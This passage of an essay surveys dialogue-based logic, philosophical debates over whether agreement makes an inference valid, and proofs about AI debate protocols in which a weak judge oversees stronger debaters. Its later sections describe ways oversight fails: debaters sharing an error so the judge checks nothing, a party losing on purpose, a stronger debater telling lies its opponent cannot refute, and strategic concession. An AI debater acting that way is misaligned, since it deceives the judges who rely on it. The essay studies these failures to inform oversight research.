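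Dutilh Novaes answered that a thing's origins fundamentally influence its nature. Her slogan is that "a proof is and is not a dialogue". A proof no longer has two active participants, but it is still addressed to an audience and keeps parts of the original dialogue, such as assumptions granted for the sake of argument. She thinks the link between proof and dialogue is more than a helpful comparison.

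The reply convincingly accounts for assumptions and the size of steps, which are hard to explain if a proof is only a truth-preserving chain of sentences. It doesn't make agreement a source of validity, and Dutilh Novaes doesn't say that it does. She treats truth preservation as a requirement for any valid deduction. A written proof can meet that requirement before anyone has read it, and a faulty proof fails it even if every reader is persuaded. Formal versions of her account take their inference rules from elsewhere, usually from natural deduction, a standard system with rules for introducing and eliminating each logical word.

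### Skeptics with different demands

In *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, Rohan French turns the account into a precise game and illustrates it with two students. Penelope claims that "if *p*, then *r*" follows from "if *p*, then *q*" and "if *q*, then *r*". Scott grants her the two premises, along with *p*, and asks how she will get *r*. She says she could get it from *q*. He asks why he should grant *q*, and she says it follows from *p*. He asks why he should grant *p*, and she reminds him that he has already granted it.

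Scott needs no ingenuity for this, because French proves that any given claim in the game can be challenged in only one way, by granting all its "if" parts and asking for what remains. Penelope could play Scott's part herself, using a random device to pick which claim to question next. This helps explain how mathematicians could absorb the Skeptic into their method. A critic in an AI debate has a much harder job, because no fixed procedure generates the right objection.

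Penelope and Scott must also agree on what counts as an adequate answer, and French argues that this can vary with what the questioner wants to know. He considers two permissions the Prover usually has. *Contraction* lets her use a premise several times even if the Skeptic granted it only once, and *weakening* lets her leave a granted premise unused.

A coffee machine that takes two coins illustrates contraction. Suppose the Skeptic grants "if you insert a coin, then if you insert a coin, you get coffee", and also grants "you insert a coin" once. The Prover can conclude "you get coffee" only if contraction lets her use the second concession twice. Mathematicians normally allow contraction, since a true premise stays true however often it is used, but French points out that they sometimes care how many times a proof uses a premise. In 1905 Gerhard Hessenberg derived Desargues's axiom in projective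 geometry from a set of other axioms, using one of them, Pappus's axiom, three times. A Skeptic who has doubts about Pappus's axiom may want to know how often the proof relies on it.

A Skeptic who wants only relevant evidence would not accept weakening, which lets the Prover get from *p* to "if *q*, then *p*" by taking *q* as granted and then ignoring it.

Each choice of permissions gives a different logic. French proves that the Prover has a winning strategy under a given set of permissions exactly when the conclusion has a proof that uses only those permissions. He concludes that more than one logic can be correct, depending on the norms that govern the dialogue. His result covers only "if... then" statements, and he says the argument needs to be extended to the other logical words.

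In this account, agreement settles which logic is right for a community of inquirers' dialogues, because the norms the community accepts determine it. This is close to constitutive assent, but it applies to rules rather than to individual steps. Once the players have fixed the permissions, whether the Prover can always win is a mathematical fact that Scott's agreement can't change.

### Deriving the rules from interaction

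The French logician Jean-Yves Girard tried to go further and derive the rules of logic themselves from interaction. He published this theory, *ludics*, in 2001 in a long paper, "Locus Solum". Curien (2001) writes in *Preface to Locus Solum* that the whole of the logic derives from an initial concept of interactivity, and that Girard rejected many earlier attempts because they were not interactive.

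Lorenzen and Lorenz begin with sentences and a rule for each logical word, whereas Girard's basic objects are *designs*, which resemble a player's plans for an exchange. Each move takes place at a numbered address that an earlier move has opened, much as a remark in conversation opens up certain replies. When two designs meet, a move in one has to match a move that the other provides for. *Ludics and Its Applications to Natural Language Semantics* (Lecomte and Quatrini, 2009) describes the possible outcomes. The exchange *converges* if a player ends it with a special move called the *daimon*. It fails if a player makes a move that the other design doesn't provide for, and it may also go on forever.

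The daimon is the move of giving up. Catta and Piccolomini d'Aragona (2025), in *Game of Grounds*, describe it as an admission that one does not know how to continue the proof and so asserts the conclusion. Girard counts such moves among the "wrong logical rules", or paralogisms, that his system deliberately admits. He needs them because a statement and its negation can't both have proofs, so if only correct proofs could take part, a proof would never have an opponent. The daimon lets both sides at least attempt a proof.

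Girard reintroduces sentences at the end of the construction. He starts with a set of designs and collects every design that converges with all of them, which gives the tests that the set passes. He then collects every design that passes all those tests. If the result is the original set, that set counts as a formula. Girard then recovers the usual connectives of linear logic, which tracks how often each premise is used. For example, every design for one form of "C or D" comes from a design for C or a design for D. A proof is a design that meets certain conditions, one of which is that it contains no move for giving up.

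Lecomte and Quatrini apply this to ordinary arguments. Someone claims that every linguist speaks some African language. An opponent names a linguist who, she says, speaks none, and the first person names a language that this linguist does speak. The opponent may then give up or ask to check whether the linguist speaks it.

Lecomte and Quatrini use the same move to end a friendly conversation in which Annie asks Barbara about a party and then says she has learned what she wanted to know. In *Ludique* (2009), which describes similar dialogues in French, an opponent recognizes that a claim is valid and ends the exchange by accepting it. Giving up can therefore mean that a player is persuaded, satisfied or out of ideas. A judge who wants to treat a debater's surrender as evidence needs to tell these apart, although ludics doesn't have to, since the exchange converges in each case.

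A step can also enter a dialogue without anyone accepting it. Lecomte and Quatrini analyze a trick question from Aristotle, "Do you still beat your father?", as three moves in one. The questioner asks whether the man beats his father, answers yes on his behalf, and asks whether he has stopped. This skips the point where the man could have said no. If a judge treated his answer to the last question as assent to the earlier yes, the judge would be recording assent he never gave.

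Ludics has fewer fixed rules than dialogical logic. *Incarnation in Ludics and maximal cliques of paths* (2013) points out that strategies in other game-based theories belong to a type from the start, whereas the designs of ludics have no type at first. But Girard still specifies in advance how to build a design, how two designs interact and what counts as convergence. Without those specifications, the players' behavior could not determine which formulas exist.

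Catta and Piccolomini d'Aragona also connect ludics with the logician Dag Prawitz's theory of grounds, and sketch a translation that covers "if... then" statements. Prawitz defines a ground as what a person must have for her judgment to be justified. A ground for "A and B" combines a ground for A with a ground for B. A ground for "if A, then B" is a method for turning any ground for A into a ground for B. By this definition, the judge of the argument about functors has a method for turning grounds for steps 1 to 3 into a ground for step 4, but doesn't have grounds for steps 1 to 3 and can't get them by watching Alice and Bob agree.

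### Arguments that stand because nothing defeats them

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory that leaves out the inside of an argument altogether and looks only at which arguments attack which. Sanjay Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, explains the theory and its extension to dialogue. Alice and Bob's dispute over a vacation provides an example:

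- A: The traveler should go to Bali, because it is warmer. (Bob)
- B: The passport won't arrive in time for Bali. (Alice)
- C: An expedited passport takes only two weeks. (Bob)

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands. C defeats B, which was the only attack on A, so A stands too.

Dung's definitions make this exact. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another. It *defends* an argument if, for every attack on that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set is *complete* if it defends all its members and contains every argument it defends. The *grounded* set is the smallest complete set. Here any complete set must contain C, since nothing attacks C. It must then contain A, which C defends, and it can't contain B. The only complete set is therefore {A, C}, which is also the grounded set.

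In other cases, the verdict depends on the judge's standard for accepting arguments. Suppose Bob argues for Bali because it is warmer, Alice argues for Alaska because it is wilder, and each argument attacks the other. There are three complete sets, one containing only Bob's argument, one containing only Alice's, and one empty. The grounded set is the empty one, so a cautious judge accepts neither argument. A more permissive judge, who accepts anything in at least one of the largest complete sets, could accept either. Someone has to choose between these standards before the debate, and also define what counts as an attack. In some versions, an attack fails if its source is less reliable than its target's.

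Modgil also describes dialogues in which players can concede a statement, but conceding it does not change its status. To find out who is winning, one works backward from the last replies. A statement is winning if every attack on it is losing, so a statement that nobody attacked is winning. If Alice says, "I grant that an expedited passport takes two weeks," C has the same status as if she had said nothing.

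For these dialogues, Modgil reports theorems that a claim wins exactly when it is justified in the framework built from everything the players have asserted. The theorems assume that the players "play logically perfectly", meaning that they make every argument that the rules allow and that can be constructed from what has been said. Even perfect play covers only information that somebody has brought up. Suppose the passport office has suspended its expedited service, and call this D. If neither player mentions it, the grounded set remains {A, C} and Bali wins. If Alice mentions it, D defeats C, the grounded set becomes {B, D}, and Bali no longer wins.

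## Philosophical arguments over whether agreement can make an inference valid

The players in these games can't change the rules by agreeing on a move, but people still have to choose which rules to adopt. Some philosophers conclude that an inference is good because the people who use it accept it. Others object that people can agree on a bad inference. One argument that seems to favor the first view comes from a short comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll.

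### The Tortoise's refusal

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), borrows an argument from Euclid that runs roughly as follows:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: These two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept that Z must be true if A and B are. It challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z.

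1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But someone could accept A, B and C and still not see that Z follows from them.
2. So Achilles asks for D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees to that too, but still hasn't accepted Z.
3. Achilles now says that Logic will take the Tortoise by the throat. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic has to say is worth writing down, and has him add E: "If A and B and C and D are true, Z must be true."

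Months later, Achilles has written 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. After *n* rounds, the Tortoise has accepted *n* + 2 premises, and Achilles is no closer to Z than he was with two. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that the dialogue drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, although philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

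Achilles' mistake is to treat a rule as one more premise. Once he has written down rule C, it is another sentence to reason from, and he still needs a way to get from his sentences to the conclusion Z. The Tortoise grants every premise he asks for and refuses only the last step, to Z. If no further sentence can supply that step, it may seem that only the Tortoise's acceptance can, and that an argument works because the person who hears it accepts its steps.

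### Hamblin's criteria

The Australian logician Charles Hamblin made acceptance a standard for judging arguments in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. He compared three sets of criteria, which he called alethic (based on truth), epistemic (based on knowledge) and dialectical (based on acceptance). Seminar notes from McMaster University set them side by side:

| | Alethic | Epistemic | Dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|
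| Premises | True | Known to be true | Accepted |
| Inference | Conclusion follows reasonably immediately | Conclusion follows clearly | Passage to the conclusion is of an accepted kind |
| Unstated premises | Of a kind that arguers may omit | Taken for granted | Accepted as omissible |
| Conclusion, without the argument | No requirement | In doubt | Not accepted |

A good argument needs more than true premises, because a true premise is of no use to people who have no idea that it is true. But requiring people to know the premises is too strict, since they often have to reason from what they merely believe or accept. Hamblin imagines that A wants to convince B of a statement T and finds that B already accepts another statement, S. A can argue "S, therefore T" whether or not S and T are true, and by B's standards this is a good argument. Hamblin applies the same test to the inference, so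 A must also use a kind of reasoning that B accepts.

Some purposes also do not require strict truth. The chapter "Fallacies" in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation* compares Hamblin with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who remarked that "France is hexagonal" may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer.

Hamblin expected logicians to accuse him of settling for persuasion. According to *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010), he answered that one purpose of argument is to convince people, and that an argument can do this without meeting the standard of truth. Here he claims only that acceptance is one merit an argument can have, and validity can be another.

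He then makes the bolder claim that someone who steps outside an argument to decide who is right has no basis for doing so except their own. "Truth and validity are onlookers' concepts", he writes, and they presuppose a God's-eye view. One of the McMaster students took this to mean that when I tell you "You're right", I am only expressing my acceptance of what you accept.

Hamblin's reason doesn't fully support this conclusion. A nurse can judge a patient's temperature only by her own reading, but the temperature doesn't depend on her. Onlookers likewise have to judge for themselves whether an inference is valid, and they can be wrong.

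The judge in an AI debate is an onlooker but also the person the debaters are trying to convince. Hamblin says the acceptance that matters is that of the person being addressed. By his criteria, Bob's argument about functors has to start from what the judge accepts. Alice's acceptance of the first three steps matters only if it leads the judge to accept them too.

### Where the rules get their authority

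Hamblin also asked where the rules of dialogue get their authority. Mackenzie (2011) explains in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* how such rules express logical relations. If you have agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human, you may not then deny or question that Socrates is mortal, and you must agree to it if asked. You can avoid this only by withdrawing a premise. Under this rule, the Tortoise breaks the rules of conversation by accepting the premises but refusing the conclusion.

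Hamblin wanted to derive logic from rules like this one. In a 1971 paper on mathematical models of dialogue, he specified which dialogues were permitted in some very simple artificial languages, then worked out from these which expressions were statements or questions and which statements followed from which. For real languages, he thought the properties of expressions could be determined from "the broad pattern of their use". Agreement therefore matters at the level of a whole practice, and two people who make the same mistake once don't change the pattern.

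Hamblin credited the general idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines being asked whether human agreement decides what is true and what is false. He replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement "in form of life", not in opinions. To communicate, people must also agree in judgments. He compares this with measurement, since "measuring" would lose its meaning if people got wildly different results whenever they measured the same table. One can accept this and still say that the length of a particular table doesn't depend on what anyone agrees it is. Wittgenstein's point explains how people can share a language for making inferences, but it doesn't show that agreement makes any particular inference valid.

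### When both sides accept a fallacy

Suppose Alice and Bob are trying to find out what is wrong with a car, and both accept this argument:

1. If the battery is dead, the car won't start.
2. The car won't start.
3. So the battery is dead.

In fact, the battery is fine and the tank is empty. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid, a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*. Yet the argument meets Hamblin's dialectical criteria, because Alice and Bob accept the premises and the way of reasoning, and did not accept the conclusion beforehand.

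Such mistakes may be common. Gabbay and Woods describe a traditional list of 18 fallacies that includes affirming the consequent. According to the view behind the list, fallacies are attractive, universal and incorrigible errors. A second debater is poor protection against an error that attracts everybody. Two debaters who each make the error in one case out of ten will both make it in one case out of a hundred if their errors are independent, but in one case out of ten if they are copies of the same model and always make it together.

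A defender of agreement could say that Alice and Bob use "if" to mean "if and only if", but this would make step 3 follow and step 1 false. People do sometimes use "if" this way. A parent who says "If you finish your homework, you can go out" usually also means that the child can't go out otherwise. Step 1 would then imply that the car fails to start only when the battery is dead, and the empty tank makes this false. The conclusion is false whichever way Alice and Bob use the word.

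Hamblin could reply that only an onlooker would call Alice and Bob's reasoning bad. But if they look at the fuel gauge, they will probably say that they overlooked another possible cause, rather than that they have adopted a different convention. Like an onlooker, they need to distinguish an inference that they accept from one that works. Hamblin held that no argument settles a dispute permanently, so he could allow them to change their minds. It is harder for him to explain why they are right to do so, unless he says that their premises could be true and their conclusion false.

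If the battery had been dead after all, nobody would have noticed the mistake, and Alice and Bob would probably have reasoned the same way about the next car.

### A rule that people follow

Carroll's dialogue now looks less favorable to agreement. In Engel's (1998) *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit* ("Can logic move the mind"), Achilles returns to report what logicians have since worked out, which is that he and the Tortoise failed to distinguish a true proposition of logic from a rule of inference. *Modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p* to *q*, is something to reason with, so it does not need to be added to the premises. The judge of the argument about functors reasoned this way, inferring step 4 from steps 1 to 3 without asking for another premise.

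The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, drew the broader lesson that learning to infer is "learning to do something" and that no set of explicit rules can sum up a human activity. For example, someone could agree with every sentence in a chess manual and still not know how to play.

Engel's Achilles and Winch explain why the Tortoise's demand for more premises is misguided, but people can follow bad rules as well as good ones. Alice and Bob blamed the battery without asking for another premise, just as a competent reader of Euclid accepts Z without asking for one. The two inferences differ because A and B can't be true while Z is false, whereas Alice and Bob's premises are true and their conclusion false if the car has a good battery and an empty tank. The Tortoise has to accept Euclid's inference to be convinced by it, but refusing doesn't make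 the argument invalid, since the two sides are equal whether or not the Tortoise agrees.

Anyone who tries to justify *modus ponens* by argument will probably have to use it, or something very like it. At some point we have to rely on rules that we can't justify without circularity. It doesn't follow that our agreement makes these rules good, because two people who habitually affirmed the consequent would also be relying on a rule without further justification.

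### Settling a dispute and accepting the rules

Other philosophers have tried to give agreement a smaller role. In *From Axiom to Dialogue*, Barth and Krabbe (1982) take "prove" to mean "prove to someone." They think logicians who leave out "to someone" make logic mysterious and invite accusations of authoritarianism. On this view, Bob may prove something to Alice without proving it to the judge.

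Barth and Krabbe distinguish two ways rules can be valid. Rules have *problem-solving validity* if they are adequate for solving the problem people need them for, which here is resolving conflicts between stated opinions. They have *conventional validity* if a group has accepted them, as in a social contract.

How much the two standards achieve together depends on what "resolve" means. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe, and agree to toss a coin. They both accept the procedure and it ends the dispute, but it gives neither a reason to change their mind. Barth and Krabbe demand more. In their system, the proponent has to defend a thesis against criticism, and the players must be able to try every line of attack and defense.

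Actual assent still matters in this system, because the proponent can defend a statement by telling the opponent *Ipse dixisti!* ("You said so yourself!") if the opponent has already conceded it. But this works only against someone who has made the concession. Bob can use it against Alice for step 2 of the argument about functors, because she conceded that step, but he can't use it against the judge, who didn't.

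Barth and Krabbe also allow players to settle some elementary statements by doing an experiment, performing a computation or consulting a source. A player who has used one of these procedures can say *Verum dixi!* ("I spoke the truth!"). The players still have to accept the procedure, but their agreement doesn't determine its result.

They come closest to defining validity by agreement when they adapt a kind of mathematical model that the logician Saul Kripke had used to represent the growth of knowledge. Their version represents the growth of agreement in a group. A model contains possible situations, some of which can develop into others, and whatever the group agrees on in one situation remains agreed in all later ones. The rules for the logical words include these:

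- The group agrees on "A or B" if it agrees on A or agrees on B.
- It agrees on "if A, then B" if, now and in every later situation, it agrees on B whenever it agrees on A.
- It agrees on "not A" if it doesn't agree on A now or in any later situation.

Suppose some mathematicians haven't agreed on *p* but may do so later. They don't agree on "not *p*" either, because they may later accept *p*. They therefore don't agree on "*p* or not *p*", which is why this formula is not a law of intuitionistic logic.

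An inference is valid if no model contains a situation in which the group agrees on the premises but not on the conclusion. For example, Alice and Bob may both infer that a car's battery is dead from the premises that the car won't start and that it won't start if the battery is dead. This definition correctly classifies their inference as invalid, because a group could agree on both premises without agreeing that the battery is dead.

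The definition works because the agreement it uses is ideal. Any group in these models that accepts A and "if A, then B" also accepts B, so the Tortoise could never belong to such a group. Although Barth and Krabbe keep the word "agreement", whether an inference is valid depends on all the possible models, not on what any actual group accepts.

### Pragma-dialectics

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst of the University of Amsterdam took up the two standards in their theory of argumentation, *pragma-dialectics*. They propose ten rules for a critical discussion, which should both help people resolve a difference of opinion and be acceptable to them. Under the first rule, nobody may prevent anyone else from putting forward a view or doubting one. The textbook chapter *Ideal model of critical dialogue* gives the example of someone who will discuss the style and layout of a new kitchen but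 refuses to discuss whether to remodel at all.

Before arguing, the two sides agree on starting points that neither may later deny. This is licensing assent from the actual participants. Another rule requires their reasoning to be logically valid, or to become valid once they state an unexpressed premise, and their agreement can't replace this requirement.

Alice and Bob's argument about the car breaks the validity rule, but they could repair it by adding the premise "Only a dead battery stops this car from starting." If both accept this premise, the conclusion follows and they can resolve their dispute without breaking a rule, even though the battery is fine. The validity rule exposes the bad inference, but only Alice and Bob can challenge the false premise, and they both already believe it.

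*Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* (2006) calls van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory "consensualistic" because it takes the aim of argument to be eliminating a difference of opinion, and asks what the theory can contribute to true or justified belief. If Alice and Bob want to know why their car won't start, ending their disagreement is not enough, because they could agree on the wrong cause. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst could fairly reply that their rules are meant to make discussions reasonable, not infallible, and that Alice and Bob can start a new discussion if they later notice that the fuel gauge reads empty. But a judge who relies on their agreement still needs some other reason to believe their starting points.

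### Habermas on truth and moral rightness

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas at first explained truth in terms of agreement. He distinguished claims about facts, claims about norms and expressions of a speaker's experience. Hemmingsen, in *Constructing a Global Account of Reason*, objects that this division gives Western speakers an advantage and so undermines the equality Habermas wanted.

In a 1973 essay on theories of truth, Habermas proposed that a statement is true if everyone who could join a discussion of it would agree to it. People sometimes agree because they are afraid, badly informed or short of time, so he meant agreement in an ideal discussion, where everyone has the same opportunity to speak and to question others, and only the better argument persuades anyone.

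People in a perfectly fair discussion, idealized to remove fear and haste, can still lack evidence. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head on the morning he died, but nobody will ever find out what it was, however fair the discussion. Habermas could also have required participants to have all the relevant evidence and make no mistakes. They would then agree on the truth, but only because he had defined the ideal to guarantee it, so their agreement would no longer explain what makes the statement true.

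Critics including Albrecht Wellmer and Cristina Lafont raised objections of this kind, and by *Truth and Justification* (1999) Habermas had given up the consensus theory of truth. He argued that a true statement stays true even if the justification that convinced everyone of it later fails. When we talk about facts, we assume a world that exists independently of us and that even our best-supported beliefs may get wrong. The same reasoning applies to inference. A valid inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and agreement can't guarantee this if it doesn't make statements true.

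Habermas kept a consensus account of moral rightness because he thinks moral norms don't describe an independent world. He holds that calling a norm right means saying it deserves everyone's acceptance, and that it deserves this if all the people it affects could accept it in a fair discussion that took account of everyone's interests. For example, whether a hospital's rule for sharing out night shifts is fair may well depend on whether the nurses and everyone else affected could accept it, whereas the number of nurses who worked last night doesn't depend on what anyone would agree to. People who believe in independent moral facts will object that a rule deserves acceptance because it is fair, not the other way round.

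Even in the moral case, Habermas makes rightness depend on ideal rather than actual agreement, so the nurses could all accept an unfair schedule because they fear losing their jobs. Their actual assent is fallible evidence of what they would accept under better conditions. Habermas still wants real discussions, because anyone who imagines what other people would accept may misjudge their interests. If two AI debaters agree that a schedule is fair without hearing from any of the nurses, the judge has learned only what the debaters think the nurses could accept.

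## Proofs about debate in which undisputed steps go unchecked

Computer scientists have proved that a judge can correctly settle a dispute between two far more capable parties while checking almost nothing they agree on. Each proof depends on stated conditions, so readers can work out what the judge gains from the parties' agreement and when that gain disappears. The model of a weak verifier hearing several stronger parties, at least one of them honest, is older than AI debate. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces it to Uriel Feige and colleagues, who also observed that the parties can be viewed as competing.

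### Ten questions about 1,024 steps

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, devised a method that lets a client hand a long computation to several untrusted servers and be sure to find the correct answer if at least one server is honest. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the version with two parties and a referee.

Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbered slips that record deposits and withdrawals, starting from a balance of zero. Alice says the final balance is $5,000, and Bob says it is $5,300. The referee has time to read one slip but not all of them.

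1. The referee asks both for the balance after slip 512. They give the same figure, so they must part ways somewhere in the second half.
2. The referee asks for the balance after slip 768. This time they differ, so they must part ways between slips 512 and 768.
3. The referee keeps halving the interval, asking about slips 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 702 and 701. After these ten questions, Alice and Bob agree that the balance after slip 700 is $2,000. After slip 701, Alice says it is $2,150 and Bob says $2,450.
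4. The referee reads slip 701, which records a deposit of $150. Since 2,000 + 150 = 2,150, Alice wins.

Ten questions are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a computation of 10 billion steps, 34 would do.

To check Alice's and Bob's balances after slip 701, the referee needed the balance after slip 700. The referee has read none of the first 700 slips and took that balance, $2,000, entirely from Alice and Bob. It is correct if at least one party is honest, meaning that this party carries out every step correctly and reports the results truthfully. The honest party's balance is then correct, and the other party gave the same one. The referee doesn't need to know which of them is honest.

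The referee also relies on this assumption for the slips after 701, which nobody checks either. Bob got slip 701 wrong, so he is not honest. Since at least one of the two is honest, Alice must be, and her final balance is therefore correct.

In real computations, the state after each step may fill a computer's whole memory, so the parties instead send a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the state. Finding two different states with the same hash is practically impossible. To check the disputed step, the referee asks one party for the few pieces of memory that the step uses, along with proof that they match the last agreed hash. The last agreed state therefore also stops that party from making up data.

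Agreement on the final answer is less useful than agreement on the steps. Nehab and Teixeira wanted to settle disputes among many parties with a knockout tournament, but found that a dishonest party could claim the correct result and then lose its match on purpose. An honest party therefore can't let another party argue for it just because they share a conclusion. To solve this, they had every party commit at the start to a fingerprint of all its intermediate states. Parties with the same fingerprint form a team, and any member can answer for the others because they can no longer give different answers. The referee doesn't count votes, and in one test a single honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a computation of about 10 billion instructions.

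### The same dispute with a shared error

Now suppose that slip 300 records a withdrawal of $80, and that Alice and Bob both read it as a deposit. From then on, both their balances are $160 too high. The referee asks the same ten questions and hears the same answers. Alice and Bob agree about slip 512, so the search moves to the second half and the referee never checks slip 300. The referee reads slip 701, finds the $150 deposit and accepts Alice's total of $5,000, although the true balance is $4,840.

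The referee would have found the mistake by reading slip 300, but had no reason to choose it. The whole exchange is the same as in the first case, so no rule for judging it could give the right verdict in both. The guarantee doesn't apply here because neither party is honest in the required sense, even though both may be sincere. If Bob had read slip 701 correctly and made no other mistake, he would have reported $5,000 too. As Nehab and Teixeira write, "If they match, there is no dispute," so the referee would have checked nothing.

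Developers use this method for blockchains, shared records kept by many computers, where an accepted result can trigger payments. If nobody disputes a result in time, the debaters' agreement makes it official, just as two chess players can make their game a draw by agreeing to one, but it doesn't make the sum correct.

### Perfect play and PSPACE

Debaters can use the same halving method to argue about a count. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are only 6.

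- She says that 4 of them are between 1 and 8 and 3 between 9 and 16. Bob disputes the second figure.
- She says that 1 is between 9 and 12 and 2 are between 13 and 16. Bob disputes the second figure again.
- She says that 1 is in the pair 13 and 14, and 1 in the pair 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second pair.
- She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. The judge notices that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

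The judge only had to check that Alice's figures added up and test one number. With numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there would be about 10³⁰ candidates, but Bob could still narrow them to one in 100 halvings.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, even if the computer would take astronomically long. "Limited" here means *polynomial*, or growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems solvable with polynomial memory form the class PSPACE. A judge who hears one statement from Alice and no reply can decide only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

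To state the theorem formally, let L be the set of questions whose correct answer is yes. If L is in PSPACE, then there is a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial number of moves n such that, for every question q,

q is in L if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

Here ∃ means "there is a" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the ∃ values and tries to make H output 1, while Bob chooses the ∀ values and tries to make it output 0. The formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. The proof relies on a standard result that every PSPACE problem can take this form.

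Take the formula ∃x ∀y ∃z [(x or y) and (y ≠ z)], in which each letter is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Alice picks x, Bob picks y, and Alice picks z. Working backward from the last move shows who should win:

| Alice's x | Bob's y | Can Alice win with the right z? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No, because x and y are both false |
| 0 | 1 | Yes, with z = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes, with z = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes, with z = 0 |

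If Alice picks x = 0, Bob beats her with y = 0. If she picks x = 1, she has a winning z for either choice of y, so the formula is true. In a debate, Alice might pick x = 1, Bob might pick y = 0, and Alice might then pick z = 1. The judge puts these three values into the bracket, finds it true and rules for Alice. The judge never checks what would have happened if Bob had picked y = 1.

V(x, y) is 1 if Alice can still win after x and y, and 0 if she can't. A perfect Bob always picks a y that minimizes V(x, y), so if V is 1 for the y he picked, it must also be 1 for the other y. His choice is therefore conclusive evidence about the option he passed over. If Bob is imperfect, the evidence is no longer conclusive, because Alice may win with a false formula, just as a proponent in a logical dialogue game can win a single play with an invalid thesis.

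The theorem assumes that:

- Both debaters always find the best move, however much computation it takes.
- The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by letting the other off.
- The judge applies H without mistakes, and H is a suitable test for the question.
- Nothing is left to chance. In a simulation with random steps, Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

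Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the incentives in debate, objects that debate reaches the full power of PSPACE only if the judge behaves strangely, accepting claims about enormous computations until someone disproves them. This amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. A judge who weighed each claim on its merits would decide only NP. The 2018 theorem assumes perfect play instead of honesty. When Alice's answer is right, she has a strategy that always wins, and when it is wrong, Bob has one. But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce debaters who use these strategies.

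The same essay proposes a different game, in which a debater earns 1 point for a convincing objection but loses 2 if the opponent then refutes it. A debater who concedes loses no further points. If both debaters are honest, each concedes as soon as there is nothing left to correct. But a debater who expects even a correct objection to be refuted more than half the time also does better to concede, and the judge sees a concession in both cases.

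Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. They represent the computation as a circuit of logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts the whole list, in which case the judge rules for Alice, or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. With 1,024 gates, the judge reads 13 bits, of which 10 identify the gate and 3 give Alice's values for its output and two inputs. The judge doesn't check whether those inputs are correct. If Alice's final output is wrong, at least one gate's listed output doesn't follow from its listed inputs, and Bob has to find only one such gate. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open how much a judge would need to read with more realistic debaters.

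### What an honest debater has to know

Under Irving and colleagues' theorem, an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in *doubly-efficient* debate, an honest debater can win a debate about a computation of T steps in time roughly proportional to T log T, not much longer than it takes to run the computation once. This holds even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

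The computations can include questions that only people can answer. The theory treats human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn and writes a plan for reviewing the studies. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Debater A carries out the plan and records each step, and debater B looks for a step that A got wrong. The judge checks only the step B names, so if B objects to the exclusion of one study, people have to judge only that study.

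In the simplest version, where people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. An honest B, though, has to check all of A's steps, and so must use what it learned in training to predict what people would say about every study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating the debaters' ability to do this. They also require an argument that people could in principle check in full. Without that condition, a dishonest debater might produce an argument whose flaw the honest one could not feasibly find.

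Because people disagree, a second version uses probabilities. Debater A might claim a ¾ chance that a person would call the study flawed. If B objects, the judge polls human raters, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to ¾. If B never objects, the judge accepts A's final answer without polling anyone.

The number of raters the judge needs depends on how sensitive the final answer is to their judgments. Let K be a number such that shifting the probability of every human answer by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of judgments grows with K², and it doesn't grow with T unless K does. The published protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 samples to settle a disputed judgment. That is about 20 million when K = 1, so even a number of judgments that doesn't grow with T can be far too many.

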